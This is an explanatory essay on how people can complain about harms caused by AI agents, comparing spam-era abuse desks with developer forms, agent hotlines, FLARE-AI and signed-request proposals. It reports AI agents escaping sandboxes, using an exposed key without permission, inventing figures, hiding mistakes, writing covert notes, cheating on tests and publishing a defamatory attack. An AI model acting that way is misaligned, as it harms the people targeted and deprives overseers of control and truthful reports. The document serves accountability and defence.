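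A fair ranking is hard to produce. Raw counts make big providers look worst. Dividing by the number of subscribers works for companies that sell home connections, but not for a university or a hosting company. One infected computer can count several times because many home connections change their IP address regularly, and ten computers sharing an address count once. A provider that blocks port 25 may also look cleaner in spam data while its customers' computers are still infected. Providers may not want the publicity either. The public version of the evaluation refers to a member's network as "NL10" and leaves the members to compare their results among themselves.

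### Spam, hosting and home networks compared

| | What neglect costs the provider | Typical response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam from the provider's network | Bounced mail, customer calls, lost business | Fast once a listing affects many customers |
| Phishing page on a hosted site | Repeated demands from the imitated company, legal risk | Often within hours if the company pursues it |
| Weakness in a hosted site | Usually nothing | Forwarded to the customer |
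| Infected home computer that sends spam | Blocklisting, reports from other providers | Some customers get a warning or lose their connection |
| Infected home computer that only steals data | Little or nothing | Usually none |

The studies measured these cases in different ways, so the table can't show how much faster one response was than another. The most informative comparisons are within a single type of company. The same Internet provider, with the same staff and budget, pursued customers whose computers sent spam but ignored those whose computers only stole passwords. The same hosts deleted phishing pages but left the weaknesses that had let the criminals in. The problems these companies ignored could cause victims equally serious losses, but only the problems they acted on cost the companies money.

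Phishing is a partial exception. A phishing page causes its host little trouble on its own, but the imitated bank, or a firm it hires, makes trouble for the host by complaining until the page is gone. Ana doesn't have the resources to do that over one pill advertisement.

This pressure on providers can also fade without anyone deciding to remove it. The AbuseHUB evaluators noted that by 2016 criminals were buying less botnet capacity to send spam, so fewer infected home computers were sending it. Spam traps caught fewer of these computers, and the blocklists that had once got their providers' attention had less to list.

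## Where people can complain about AI agents today

Ana can find out which hosting company to write to, even if the company is slow. Rob Pike and Scott Shambaugh, two programmers, had trouble with AI agents in the winter of 2025–26. Pike could see who was responsible from the email he received, but Shambaugh waited almost a week for someone to come forward anonymously.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

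Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an AI agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun used its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, to propose a small change to make the library faster (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib only accepts code if a human who understands the code is involved.

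The agent looked up his past work and personal information and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice, blamed his decision on insecurity, and presented invented details as facts.

Shambaugh could see the agent's GitHub account and blog, and could tell that it probably ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, but none of this identified a person. He explained why on 12 February in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), now also in the AI Incident Database. Running an OpenClaw agent requires no registration, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified X account. No company could switch such agents off centrally, because they run on hundreds of thousands of personal computers with a mix of commercial and open-source models.

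Shambaugh appealed to the operator in public. He wrote that he wasn't upset, that they could contact him anonymously, and that anyone unsure whether the agent was theirs should check what it had been doing. The agent apologised but kept proposing code to other projects, and the attack stayed online. A day later, Shambaugh reported that nobody had claimed the agent and that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took its side.

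In a third post on his blog, The Shamblog, he asked anyone who claimed to be the operator to prove it by sending him a code and then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts. A reader had shown him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. The records covered 59 hours of work, day and night, and the attack came about eight hours in. They were good evidence that software was doing the work, but they didn't show whose software it was.

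The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. They called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, they apologised and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. In his fourth post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an AI.

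The operator also mentioned that the agent had told them about the bad reaction. They had replied, "you should act more professional." So a complaint had reached the one person who could end the matter, through the agent itself, but had led only to that advice.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that there would be a public record of what had happened. By 21 February, the agent's profile carried a notice that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator had deleted its virtual machine and rented server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

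The agent ran on a rented server, so a hosting company was involved, probably one with an abuse desk. Shambaugh had no way to identify the company because he met the agent only on GitHub, which presumably had the server's IP address, but he didn't. The model developers would have been little help either, because the operator had switched between models from several of them and each saw only part of what the agent was doing.

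A second falsehood from the same week was resolved faster. The news site Ars Technica published an article containing quotes from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. He asked on his blog for a correction, and within days the site had withdrawn the article and admitted the error, and its reporter had apologised. Shambaugh thought this was how accountability should work, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with.

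### Unwanted thanks from AI Village

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email from "Claude Opus 4.5" thanking him at length for his life's work. It came from an agentvillage.org address, linked to the website of a project called AI Village, and included a warning that he was dealing with an AI system. AI Village belongs to Sage, a non-profit that gives agents running on several companies' models a computer, an email account and a goal. The goal that day was "Do random acts of kindness."

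In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the incident from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It sent the message six minutes later. Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, the creators of other well-known programming languages, had already received messages from it.

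Pike complained in a furious Bluesky post that spread widely. Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, responded after Willison's article appeared on 26 December. His team had changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email and had also sent the agents a message telling them not to send it.

Binksmith conceded that this should have happened sooner. In November the project had reported that four of its agents sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors. The harm was limited because the agents had invented most of the addresses. But the organisers had known for at least a month that their agents wrote to strangers, and they changed the instructions only after a famous recipient got very angry.

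Van Rossum and the programmer Dan Abramov also complained, according to AI Village's own summary, which It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes. The summary mentions hundreds of emails. The agents then began building a prototype of an opt-in platform.

Willison first thought that Sage should have taken away the agents' email accounts. He then realised that agents with free use of a computer could sign up for new ones, so instructions had to be part of the remedy.

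The signature also led some recipients and onlookers to blame Anthropic, which makes the Claude models but had nothing to do with the experiment. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, got an email signed "Claude Haiku 4.5" and answered with a sarcastic public letter to the "purveyors" of AI in general (Hickey, in *Thanks AI!*). The florist whose address the pill spammer forged was in a similar position to Anthropic.

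An agent can also disclose that it is an AI without identifying its operator. In 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier received an email from a self-described "autonomous Claude instance" with a rented server, a little money and 24 hours to make more. Its stated rules included never claiming to be human and not borrowing its operator's identity (Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). Schneier could have traced the server only through the email's header, if at all.

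The older complaint system still applies to email from AI agents. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* treats the Christmas messages as a spam problem, and their recipients could press the spam button or write to the company that hosted the sender's mailbox. M3AAWG advises mail-sending companies to find out where a customer got each address. In this case an agent extracted the address from a code change, which would be hard to present as consent.

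Shambaugh had no ready way to file a complaint. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment (Matias 2026).

### Agents that strayed from OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had reached the Internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. OpenAI published an account, more details emerged in August, and members of Congress demanded action. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, was one of three people who investigated the incident.

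That summer, some agents carried out unauthorised cyber operations that humans missed for weeks, according to the Ukrainian article *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* ("AI agents can now inform on each other") (Сизов, 2026).

Early in September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was finding more sites by giving the published data to his own agent and having it search for the odd names the other agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other members of an online group called Swarmchasers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

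Volunteers do this detective work instead of the registry lookup where Ana found a name in a few seconds, and the results are less certain. A phrase that many agents share can suggest a common origin, but another developer's model might produce it, or a person could copy it.

### The developers' forms

If a victim suspects a particular company's model, the obvious step is to write to that company. OpenAI's *Report Content* is a web form for reporting illegal content and violations of its policies. Reporters provide links to the content and any additional information, and indicate whether they think the content is illegal, ideally citing the specific law. They must attest that their report is truthful and complete. They should receive an acknowledgement, and the report stays confidential between them and OpenAI. If OpenAI acts on a violation, it notifies the owner of the content, but it doesn't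 promise on the form to notify the reporter.

The form is built around content on OpenAI's own services. Its help page covers ChatGPT conversations, shared links, custom versions of ChatGPT, advertisements, websites made with ChatGPT, and posts on the company's forums. It doesn't list what an agent does on somebody else's website. Several of the shorter routes begin inside ChatGPT, for example with the thumbs-down button under a message, so they suit people who were using the product but not a stranger whom the agent contacted, who has no such message to click.

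OpenAI also says that its Model Quality team may review reported web domains and stop ChatGPT from relying on them. Reporting the blog that attacked Shambaugh might have kept the attack out of ChatGPT's answers. He had worried that it would come up if an employer asked ChatGPT to assess his job application.

An AI agent answers OpenAI's phone line. It can't file a report, transfer the caller to a person or start a review of an account.

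Mistral AI, a French developer, has a similar form, *Report Content*, for content that breaks its terms or the law. Anyone who reports a private chat must share it first. Again, someone an agent has insulted or spammed has no chat to share, because the chat, if there is one, belongs to the operator.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also take reports about weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI uses the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd, and Anthropic uses a similar one, HackerOne. These forms are for researchers who have found a way to make a model or product misbehave. A victim could describe the harm there, but the report wouldn't suit the form well. Shambaugh, for example, couldn't have said which model was at fault or how to reproduce the attack.

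### Hotlines for agents

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes two services that opened in September 2026 and let agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents.

Greenblatt set up one of these hotlines. Many developers confine their agents to environments where they can read web pages but not send anything. To read a page, an agent sends the page's address to a server in a GET request. Greenblatt's hotline lets the agent write its message into the address, so that requesting the page delivers the report. The agents on the German wiki had used a similar trick to post their messages. The reports go to Greenblatt, whose profile gives the hotline's address with the instruction "Don't use this if you aren't an AI".

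The other, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full Internet access, which can file a report with a one-line curl command. People can file reports too, and anyone who files one can choose to make it public.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents might use a hotline. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on a series of mathematical problems. After one found a loophole, cheating spread through the group, which claimed to have solved 34 very hard problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents opposed the cheats by checking the fake proofs, warning others and complaining to the organisers. They eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. When they got no support, they used a tool meant for reporting software faults.

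Those agents shared a task and could inspect each other's proofs, so the cheating was easy to establish. An agent that comes across another agent's work on the open web may know much less about it. Whoever reads the hotline then receives an accusation from one unidentified agent against another and has to find out who runs each.

### OpenAI's disclosures and the .agent abuse address

OpenAI now also discloses some of its agents' misbehaviour itself. In mid-September it said that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, and introduced a framework for reporting what it calls misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. According to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026), the company will prioritise new causes of misbehaviour, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions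 about safety. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

The first six reports concern:

- a model that inserted unrelated instructions, including one to disregard its normal limits, into notes it wrote for itself, in 27 known cases
- models that added instructions to such notes to hide mistakes from the user
- a model that found and used somebody's exposed access key without permission while looking up a county's earnings figures, then invented the figures anyway
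- a model that uploaded a file to the Internet so that it could cite it
- models that left each other messages in an internal software store
- agents that shared files through public file-hosting sites

In this case, the owner of the access key comes closest to being a victim outside the company. Someone in that position may learn what happened from the disclosures, but only if OpenAI has noticed the case and decided that it offers useful evidence. The framework governs what OpenAI tells the public and provides no way to submit a complaint.

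A more traditional channel may open for complaints about websites whose names end in .agent. Open Agent Registry, a company that has applied to run that ending, published its abuse rules in August 2026, before anyone could register a name. Its *agent DNS Abuse Policy* (2026) gives an abuse@ address and asks for the domain name, what happened, when, and evidence such as links, email headers or logs. Anonymous reports are welcome. The company promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally to tell the reporter what it did. It can suspend a domain, and the owner can appeal.

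In these ways it resembles a good abuse desk, but its scope is narrow. It covers phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly sending visitors to a fake site), and spam only if the spam delivers one of these. Complaints about what a website contains should go to its host or operator. Neither incident would have been covered even if both had involved .agent domains, because Pike's thank-you email was spam that delivered none of these threats and the attack on Shambaugh was website content. The .agent ending is also not a register of agents, and an agent can operate without a .agent address.

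### FLARE-AI's survey of 12 reporting systems

Someone with a complaint about an AI system has many places to send it and little help in choosing between them. *FLARE-AI* (Flaw Reporting for AI; Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 of these places and presents a form intended to connect them. It uses four terms for problems with AI systems. A "flaw", the broadest, is any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or undesirable effects. An "incident" has already caused harm, loss or a breach. Safety engineers use "hazard", and security specialists use "vulnerability", for conditions that might lead to an incident.

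The table lists the kinds of report each system accepts and the number of fields in its form. CERT, CISA and MITRE are American organisations that coordinate security work or catalogue threats. The next five systems collect reports of AI flaws and incidents.

| System | Whose AI systems | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
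| Google | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Report Content) | Its own | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
| CERT | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | 15 | 53 |
| AVID | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, known incidents | 9 | 10 |
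| AI Incident Database | Any | All | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC | Any | All | 9 | 10 |
| OECD | Any | All | 7 | 29 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | All | 6 | 17–30 |

From the comparison, and from talks with 49 experts at 32 organisations in the summer of 2025, Longpre and colleagues identified five problems.

The channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or which one applied to a given flaw, and even fewer knew of the security coordinators. People were also unsure about anonymity, publication and what would happen to a report. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations.

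It is also hard to tell which complaints a reporting system accepts. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack (text crafted to manipulate a model) but accepts reports of only three through its vulnerability programme. Each organisation classifies harms in its own way, so a report written for one is hard to reuse for another.

The forms vary widely in how much information they collect, and they still leave out details that developers need. Claude, for example, comes in several model families and versions, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box.

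Recipients seldom pass reports on. Some flaws affect many companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a conscientious reporter has to fill in a separate form for each company. Recipients want to know whether the reporter has already made the problem public, since this affects its urgency, but only the CERT and Google forms include this question.

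The last problem is that a report about a model that generates sexual images of children may contain material that is illegal even to possess. Only the AI Incident Database's form gives guidance on this.

### One form, many recipients

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and ends. The other answers determine which questions follow, so reporters aren't asked about attackers when an attack isn't plausible. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in as many as 30.

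The software then produces the report in JSON-LD, a form of JSON that links each field to a published definition so that different programs interpret it the same way. XARF is also designed for this purpose.

Reporters using FLARE-AI can download their report and send it themselves, without giving their identity or leaving a copy on the server. They can also have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators, by email or directly into the recipients' systems. If the report names a model, the software suggests relevant recipients. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI, and the project's partners include CERT, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

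The form's effect on response times is unknown. Security researchers tried early prototypes on real flaws they had found, and pointed out confusing terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, which the team then fixed. These trials tested whether people can complete the form. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on the number of reports, and on how recipients handle them, to future research. The experts they consulted were mostly North American and European.

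A bad report does more harm when it goes to many places at once. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the system if it lacks access controls. An invented flaw could waste the time of a dozen security teams, while the same report sent to curl would waste the time of one. Anonymity makes this harder to prevent, because recipients can't learn which senders to distrust. Curl's experience with AI-written reports suggests that the risk is real, though nobody has yet published figures for FLARE-AI.

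The form would have helped Shambaugh less than it helps a researcher. His case was clearly an incident, so it was in scope, and anonymity might have appealed to him. But he didn't know the model, so the software couldn't have suggested a developer. The operator, the only person who could have stopped the agent outright, isn't on any list of recipients.

### Which channels can stop a running agent

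Someone who wants an agent to stop needs to reach a party that controls its computer, its model or the accounts it uses. A fix to the model may prevent the next incident, but the agent will keep running until the fix arrives.

| Channel | Who gets the report | Effect on a running agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal to the operator | The operator, if they see it | Can stop it completely |
| Abuse desk of the agent's host | The hosting company | Can cut off the server |
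| Platform where the agent posts | The platform | Can close that account |
| OpenAI's and Mistral's content forms | The developer | Can lead to removal of content; cutting off the agent depends on finding the account behind it |
| Vulnerability forms | The developer's security staff | None directly |
| Hotlines | Greenblatt, or the site and possibly the public | None directly |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Nobody; OpenAI writes them | None directly |
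| .agent abuse address | The registry | Could make a domain unreachable, once the ending exists |
| AI Incident Database | The database | None; it records the case |
| FLARE-AI | Whoever the reporter selects | None directly; depends on the recipient |

The channels in the first three rows are older, and none was designed for agents. Developers that run the model themselves can also cut off the operator. But to act on a stranger's complaint, they have to match an insult on a website to one customer among millions, and their forms don't ask for helpful details such as the exact time of the agent's action or the account it used. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which ran on several companies' models, might just have switched to another model if it had lost access to one.

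Both operators acted after publicity, which not everyone can get. Pike is famous among programmers. Shambaugh, who wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready," had recognised the author as an AI agent before the attack appeared, knew how OpenClaw worked, and had time to write a reply the same day.

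## Which features would work for AI agents, and which would not

Ana isn't a programmer, so she is one of the thousand people Shambaugh worried about. Suppose a garden centre rents a server, puts an AI agent on it and tells the agent to find customers. The agent joins a gardening forum that Ana runs and advertises in every discussion until she closes its account. It then publishes a post called "Ana sells stolen plants" on a blog it keeps on the rented server. Ana wants the post taken down and the agent to leave her and her members alone.

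The older complaint system would get her part of the way:

| Part | What it relies on | What the agent supplies | What would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address | An IP address, and a registry that lists its holder | An IP address, if the victim can see it | Agents need an identifier that leads to a company |
| Report format | A copy of the offending message | A visible result, with the reasons in the operator's logs | New fields, and logs that survive the complaint |
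| Feedback loop | A spam button and a count of messages | A count, if the agent sends many similar messages | Severe complaints need a route that ignores the rate |
| Abuse desk | A provider that can disconnect the customer | Several companies that can each stop part of the agent | A quick pause that is easy to reverse |
| Pressure | Companies that refuse mail from bad networks | Websites that can refuse agents that identify themselves | Agents need a reason to identify themselves |

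### Finding someone to write to

Ana is luckier than Shambaugh because she runs the forum, and her server logged the IP address the agent connected from. A registry lookup identifies the hosting company.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that even a logged address may not reliably identify an agent, because cloud platforms add layers of ownership. The platform publishes a list of its addresses, a company that rents servers there republishes some of them as its agent's, and little links the second list to the company.

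*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written for an IETF working group by employees of Cloudflare and Google, describes this confusion and proposes an alternative. Under its protocol, the company behind an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. Each time the agent contacts a website, its software sends the web address of the published key, a signature made with the secret key, and a list of what the signature covers and when it expires. The website fetches the published key, checks the signature and stores the key for next time. It can then log, slow down or block requests signed under that web address, much as it would requests from an IP address. The web address stays the same when the agent moves to another server or the company replaces its keys.

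A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", and an operator can abandon one address and set up another. They accept this because the protocol is for honest companies that want websites to recognise them.

It would still help Ana. Meunier and Major expect the bot's provider to hold the secret key, so the web address would often lead to the company that sold the garden centre its agent. That company has the customer's account, as a hosting company does. Ana could also fall back on Crocker's convention and write to abuse@ at the domain in the web address. An operator who runs free software at home has no such company. They would have to sign with their own key, and could choose not to sign.

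The signature might also prove less than Ana needs. It only has to cover the website's name, so anyone who observes a signed request can reuse the signature on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The signature doesn't cover the content of a post unless the agent adds a digest, a short fingerprint of that content. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. Ana's log could therefore show that someone with the company's signature reached her forum that day, but not that the company's agent wrote the adverts. Websites may ask for a fuller signature, and a forum would be wise to require a digest for every post.

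An agent's signature identifies a key but doesn't provide an address for complaints. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each agent publish a JSON card with its name, its purpose and the number of requests to expect from it. An optional "contacts" field holds addresses such as bot-support@example.com. This field is the closest current proposal to an abuse@ address for agents, and it resembles the complaint address that RFC 9477 puts in an email's header.

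Everything on the card is the agent's own claim, and nobody tests the mailbox. The registries' experience suggests that many such mailboxes would stop working by accident. The proposal uses "registry" for any list of cards or key addresses, which could be a file on GitHub. The RIPE NCC can take back IP addresses, but removing a card from a list would do little to an agent.

A complaint address carried by the agent also sends the complaint to the accused. Ana would be giving her name and email address to whoever set the agent on her. The Daily Stormer got the names of people who complained about it this way. The mailbox might also belong to the agent, and the complaints that reached MJ Rathbun's operator through the agent achieved little. The contact should belong to the company that provides the agent, and the operator could add a separate address.

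To identify an agent's operator, Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep the identity private and release it when someone has good reason to ask, as Internet providers do in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues also propose an ID for each "instance" of an agent, meaning one model with its tools and memory working for one user. If the garden centre's agent started helpers to write to different people, the ID could show that they belonged together.

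| | What Ana would learn | Who vouches for it | How an operator could avoid it | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IP address | A hosting company and its abuse contact | Ana's own server and a registry | Act through a website that hides it | In use |
| Contact on an agent's card | A mailbox | Nobody | Leave it out | Draft by three individuals |
| Signed request | A web address | Whoever controls that address | Don't sign, or change address | Working-group draft |
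| Identity binding | A route to the operator, perhaps through an intermediary | Whoever checked the identity | Stay on websites that don't require it | Research proposal |

Identity binding would help Ana most, but it also has the most serious drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers would learn from leaked records of agents' activity which agents are worth hijacking. Signed requests avoid most of these problems. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to an individual person because websites could use them for tracking.

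Signed requests are also the furthest along of the three newer ideas, though the work is late. The IETF approved the group's charter in October 2025, with two main specifications due for submission by April 2026. Meunier and Major's September draft is still version 00. According to slides in the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, the first meeting left the group without a clear view of its scope. The charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, includes AI agents that act on websites for their users, but excludes identifying those users, tracking any bot's reputation, and detecting bots that don't take part. It covers only web traffic, though email has its own signatures. A finished standard would let Ana recognise the agent when it came back, but would not tell her whom it works for or whether other forums had trouble with it.

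### The complaint as a record

Suppose the agent signed its requests and Ana wants to send a complaint that software can read. She could start from XARF and add four fields of her own at the end:

```
{
  "xarf_version": "4.2.0",
  "report_id": "b71e2f04-58c3-4d19-8e6a-0c9d3a7f1b25",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-16T10:05:00Z",
  "reporter": {
    "org": "Ana's Garden Forum",
    "contact": "ana@gardenforum.example",
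    "domain": "gardenforum.example"
  },
  "sender": {
    "org": "Ana's Garden Forum",
    "contact": "ana@gardenforum.example",
    "domain": "gardenforum.example"
  },
  "source_identifier": "203.0.113.80",
  "category": "messaging",
  "type": "spam",
  "first_seen": "2026-11-16T09:41:00Z",
  "evidence": [
    {
      "content_type": "text/plain",
      "payload": "QW5hIHNlbGxzIHN0b2xlbiBwbGFudHM=",
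      "description": "Title of the post on the agent's blog",
      "size": 23
    }
  ],
  "agent_id": "https://agents.example/leafy-leads",
  "agent_action": "published_post",
  "agent_running": "unknown",
  "remedy_requested": ["keep_logs", "remove_post", "stop_contact"]
}
```

The payload decodes to the title of the post. A real report would include the whole post, its web address and the forum's log.

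| Information | ARF | XARF 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is complaining | The report's own email header | reporter, sender |
| IP address | Source-IP | source_identifier |
| Time of the harm | Arrival-Date | first_seen |
| Kind of harm | Feedback-Type | category, type |
| Evidence | The original email | evidence |
| Which agent | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the agent did | The text part | description, as free text |
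| Whether it is still running | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the reporter wants | The text part | description, as free text |

ARF could handle a complaint about the agent's sales emails but not this one, because an ARF report must include the reported email or its headers. ARF's User-Agent field identifies the software that generated the report, not the AI agent that caused the harm.

XARF comes much closer, though the type in Ana's record is a compromise. The adverts on the forum were spam, but none of the 32 types in *xarf-rs 0.1.4* covers false accusations or is specific to AI agents. The spam type is also better suited to email. The example in *xarf-rs 0.1.1* gives SMTP, the protocol for sending mail, as a detail of the spam. It would be better to let any report include the agent fields, and to add a type for false accusations, whether agents or people wrote them. A new "agent" type would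 be a poor solution, because agents send spam, guess passwords and copy websites just as other software does, and the victim may not know that an agent was responsible.

XARF software would normally accept Ana's four extra fields with a warning, but the validator in *xarf-rs 0.1.3* rejects unknown fields in strict mode. Until the XARF project adopts such fields, Ana should repeat their contents in the description, an official field that a person at the desk can read.

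Whether the agent is running affects how urgent the complaint is, but the field for it needs an "unknown" option, like the one testers of FLARE-AI's form asked for. Ana can see that the agent hasn't returned to her forum, but not whether it is running elsewhere.

Spam reports have no field for a remedy because everyone knows what the victim wants. A complaint about an agent would need one, because the agent may have bought something, deleted files or published a lie, and each calls for a different remedy. Chan and colleagues call for ways to reverse an agent's actions, or "rollbacks", and note that banks already cancel fraudulent payments and social networks remove posts. But nobody can undo a physical injury, and a retraction may not reach everyone who read that Ana sells stolen plants. Easy reversals could also make operators careless, since someone else would pay for the repair. Chan and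 colleagues suggest handling this as insurers do, by charging users premiums or a share of the cost.

### Evidence that only the operator has

A spam victim has the whole offence in their inbox. Ana has the post, the adverts and her server's log, which show what the agent did but not why. The owner of the garden centre may have told the agent to punish anyone who got in its way. The agent may have misread an instruction to protect the business's reputation. Or another forum member may have turned the agent against Ana by hiding instructions in a post, which is known as prompt injection.

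These explanations call for different remedies. A malicious owner should lose the agent, a careless owner should rewrite its instructions, and an agent that obeys strangers needs its defences fixed. Only the agent's records, which the operator holds, can show which explanation is right.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident reports aren't enough to understand what went wrong with an agent. It says investigators also need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. It recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep this information and give it to investigators who ask. Ana isn't an investigator, and an agent's logs may be full of other people's emails and passwords, so she shouldn't expect to see them. Someone else, such as the company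 that sold the agent, would have to read them and tell her the result.

Her most urgent request is therefore that the operator keep the logs, but this can conflict with stopping the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator shut the agent down by deleting its virtual machine and rented server, which would also have deleted any logs stored only there. A complaint should ask the operator to pause the agent and save its records before deleting anything.

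The operator could also alter the logs before handing them over. If the agent used a model running on the developer's computers, the developer's request records are an independent check, but only a partial one if the agent switches between models.

Operators lack some evidence too. Chan and colleagues explain that the company running an agent may never see its effects on others. If the agent passes a harmful instruction to someone else's agent, for example, the company sees only the outgoing message. When an agent runs on a private computer, no intermediary company can monitor it, and reports from those it deals with may be the only sign of trouble. A complaint like Ana's is therefore useful to a well-meaning operator, even though it can't explain the agent's behaviour.

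### Eight complaints from 2,000 people

The garden centre's agent also sends sales emails. Suppose it writes to 2,000 people, every message reaches an inbox, and eight people press "Report spam":

8 ÷ 2,000 = 0.4%

This complaint rate is above the 0.3% that Gmail tells senders never to reach, so a mail-sending company would have grounds to act against the garden centre without reading any of the complaints. For an agent that does much the same thing many times, the complaint rate works the same way as it does for a newsletter.

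The complaint rate is a rough measure at this scale. By a simple calculation, an agent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.8% could easily draw eight complaints from 2,000 people. The rate also depends on what is counted. If the agent sent each person three emails, the rate per message would be 0.13%, well under the limit, although the agent had bothered people three times as often. For an agent that edits files or books travel, it isn't obvious whether to count tasks, actions or the people affected. An operator can also reset the rate by giving the agent a new identity.

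The larger problem is that a rate gives every complaint the same weight. Suppose nobody minds the emails and the only complaint is Ana's. The rate is then one in 2,000, or 0.05%, half the level that Google recommends staying below. The agent would meet that recommendation even though it has publicly accused an innocent person of a crime. Ana may not even be among the 2,000, since she met the agent on her forum.

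Waiting for more data doesn't help much. Suppose that an agent product does something this serious once in 10,000 contacts. An operator whose agent makes 2,000 contacts has about an 82% chance of never seeing it happen. If 1,000 such businesses use the product, their agents make two million contacts and cause about 200 such harms, but fewer than 20 of the businesses would see more than one. The rest would see either none or a single case that looked like a freak accident. Only a company that receives complaints about all these agents, such as the seller of the product or the model developer, could see the pattern.

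Severe complaints therefore need a separate route, in which a single complaint is enough to prompt human review and the report also goes to a company that can compare it with other reports. M3AAWG's priority levels for hosts already depend on the kind of harm.

One part of the feedback loop would work almost unchanged for AI agents. A mail-sending company can take Ana off a list without deciding who was right, and an agent's operator could likewise add her to a list of people the agent must not contact. The difficulty is making the agent obey that list. A block in the program that sends the agent's mail is more reliable than an instruction to the agent, but the operator needs both, as Willison concluded about AI Village.

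### Who should get the complaint, and how fast

Ana has already closed the agent's account, which is what a website can do. The operator should be next if she can find them, since only the operator can stop the agent completely, change its instructions and passwords, and take down the post without harming anything else. The company that sold the agent is a good second choice because, like a hosting company, it can reach the customer and may be able to suspend this one agent.

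The host can switch off the server and everything on it, which may include the garden centre's shop. It can see the blog post but may not want to judge whether Ana sells stolen plants. If the agent runs on a home computer, the only provider is the company that supplies the Internet connection, and cutting that connection would take the whole household offline.

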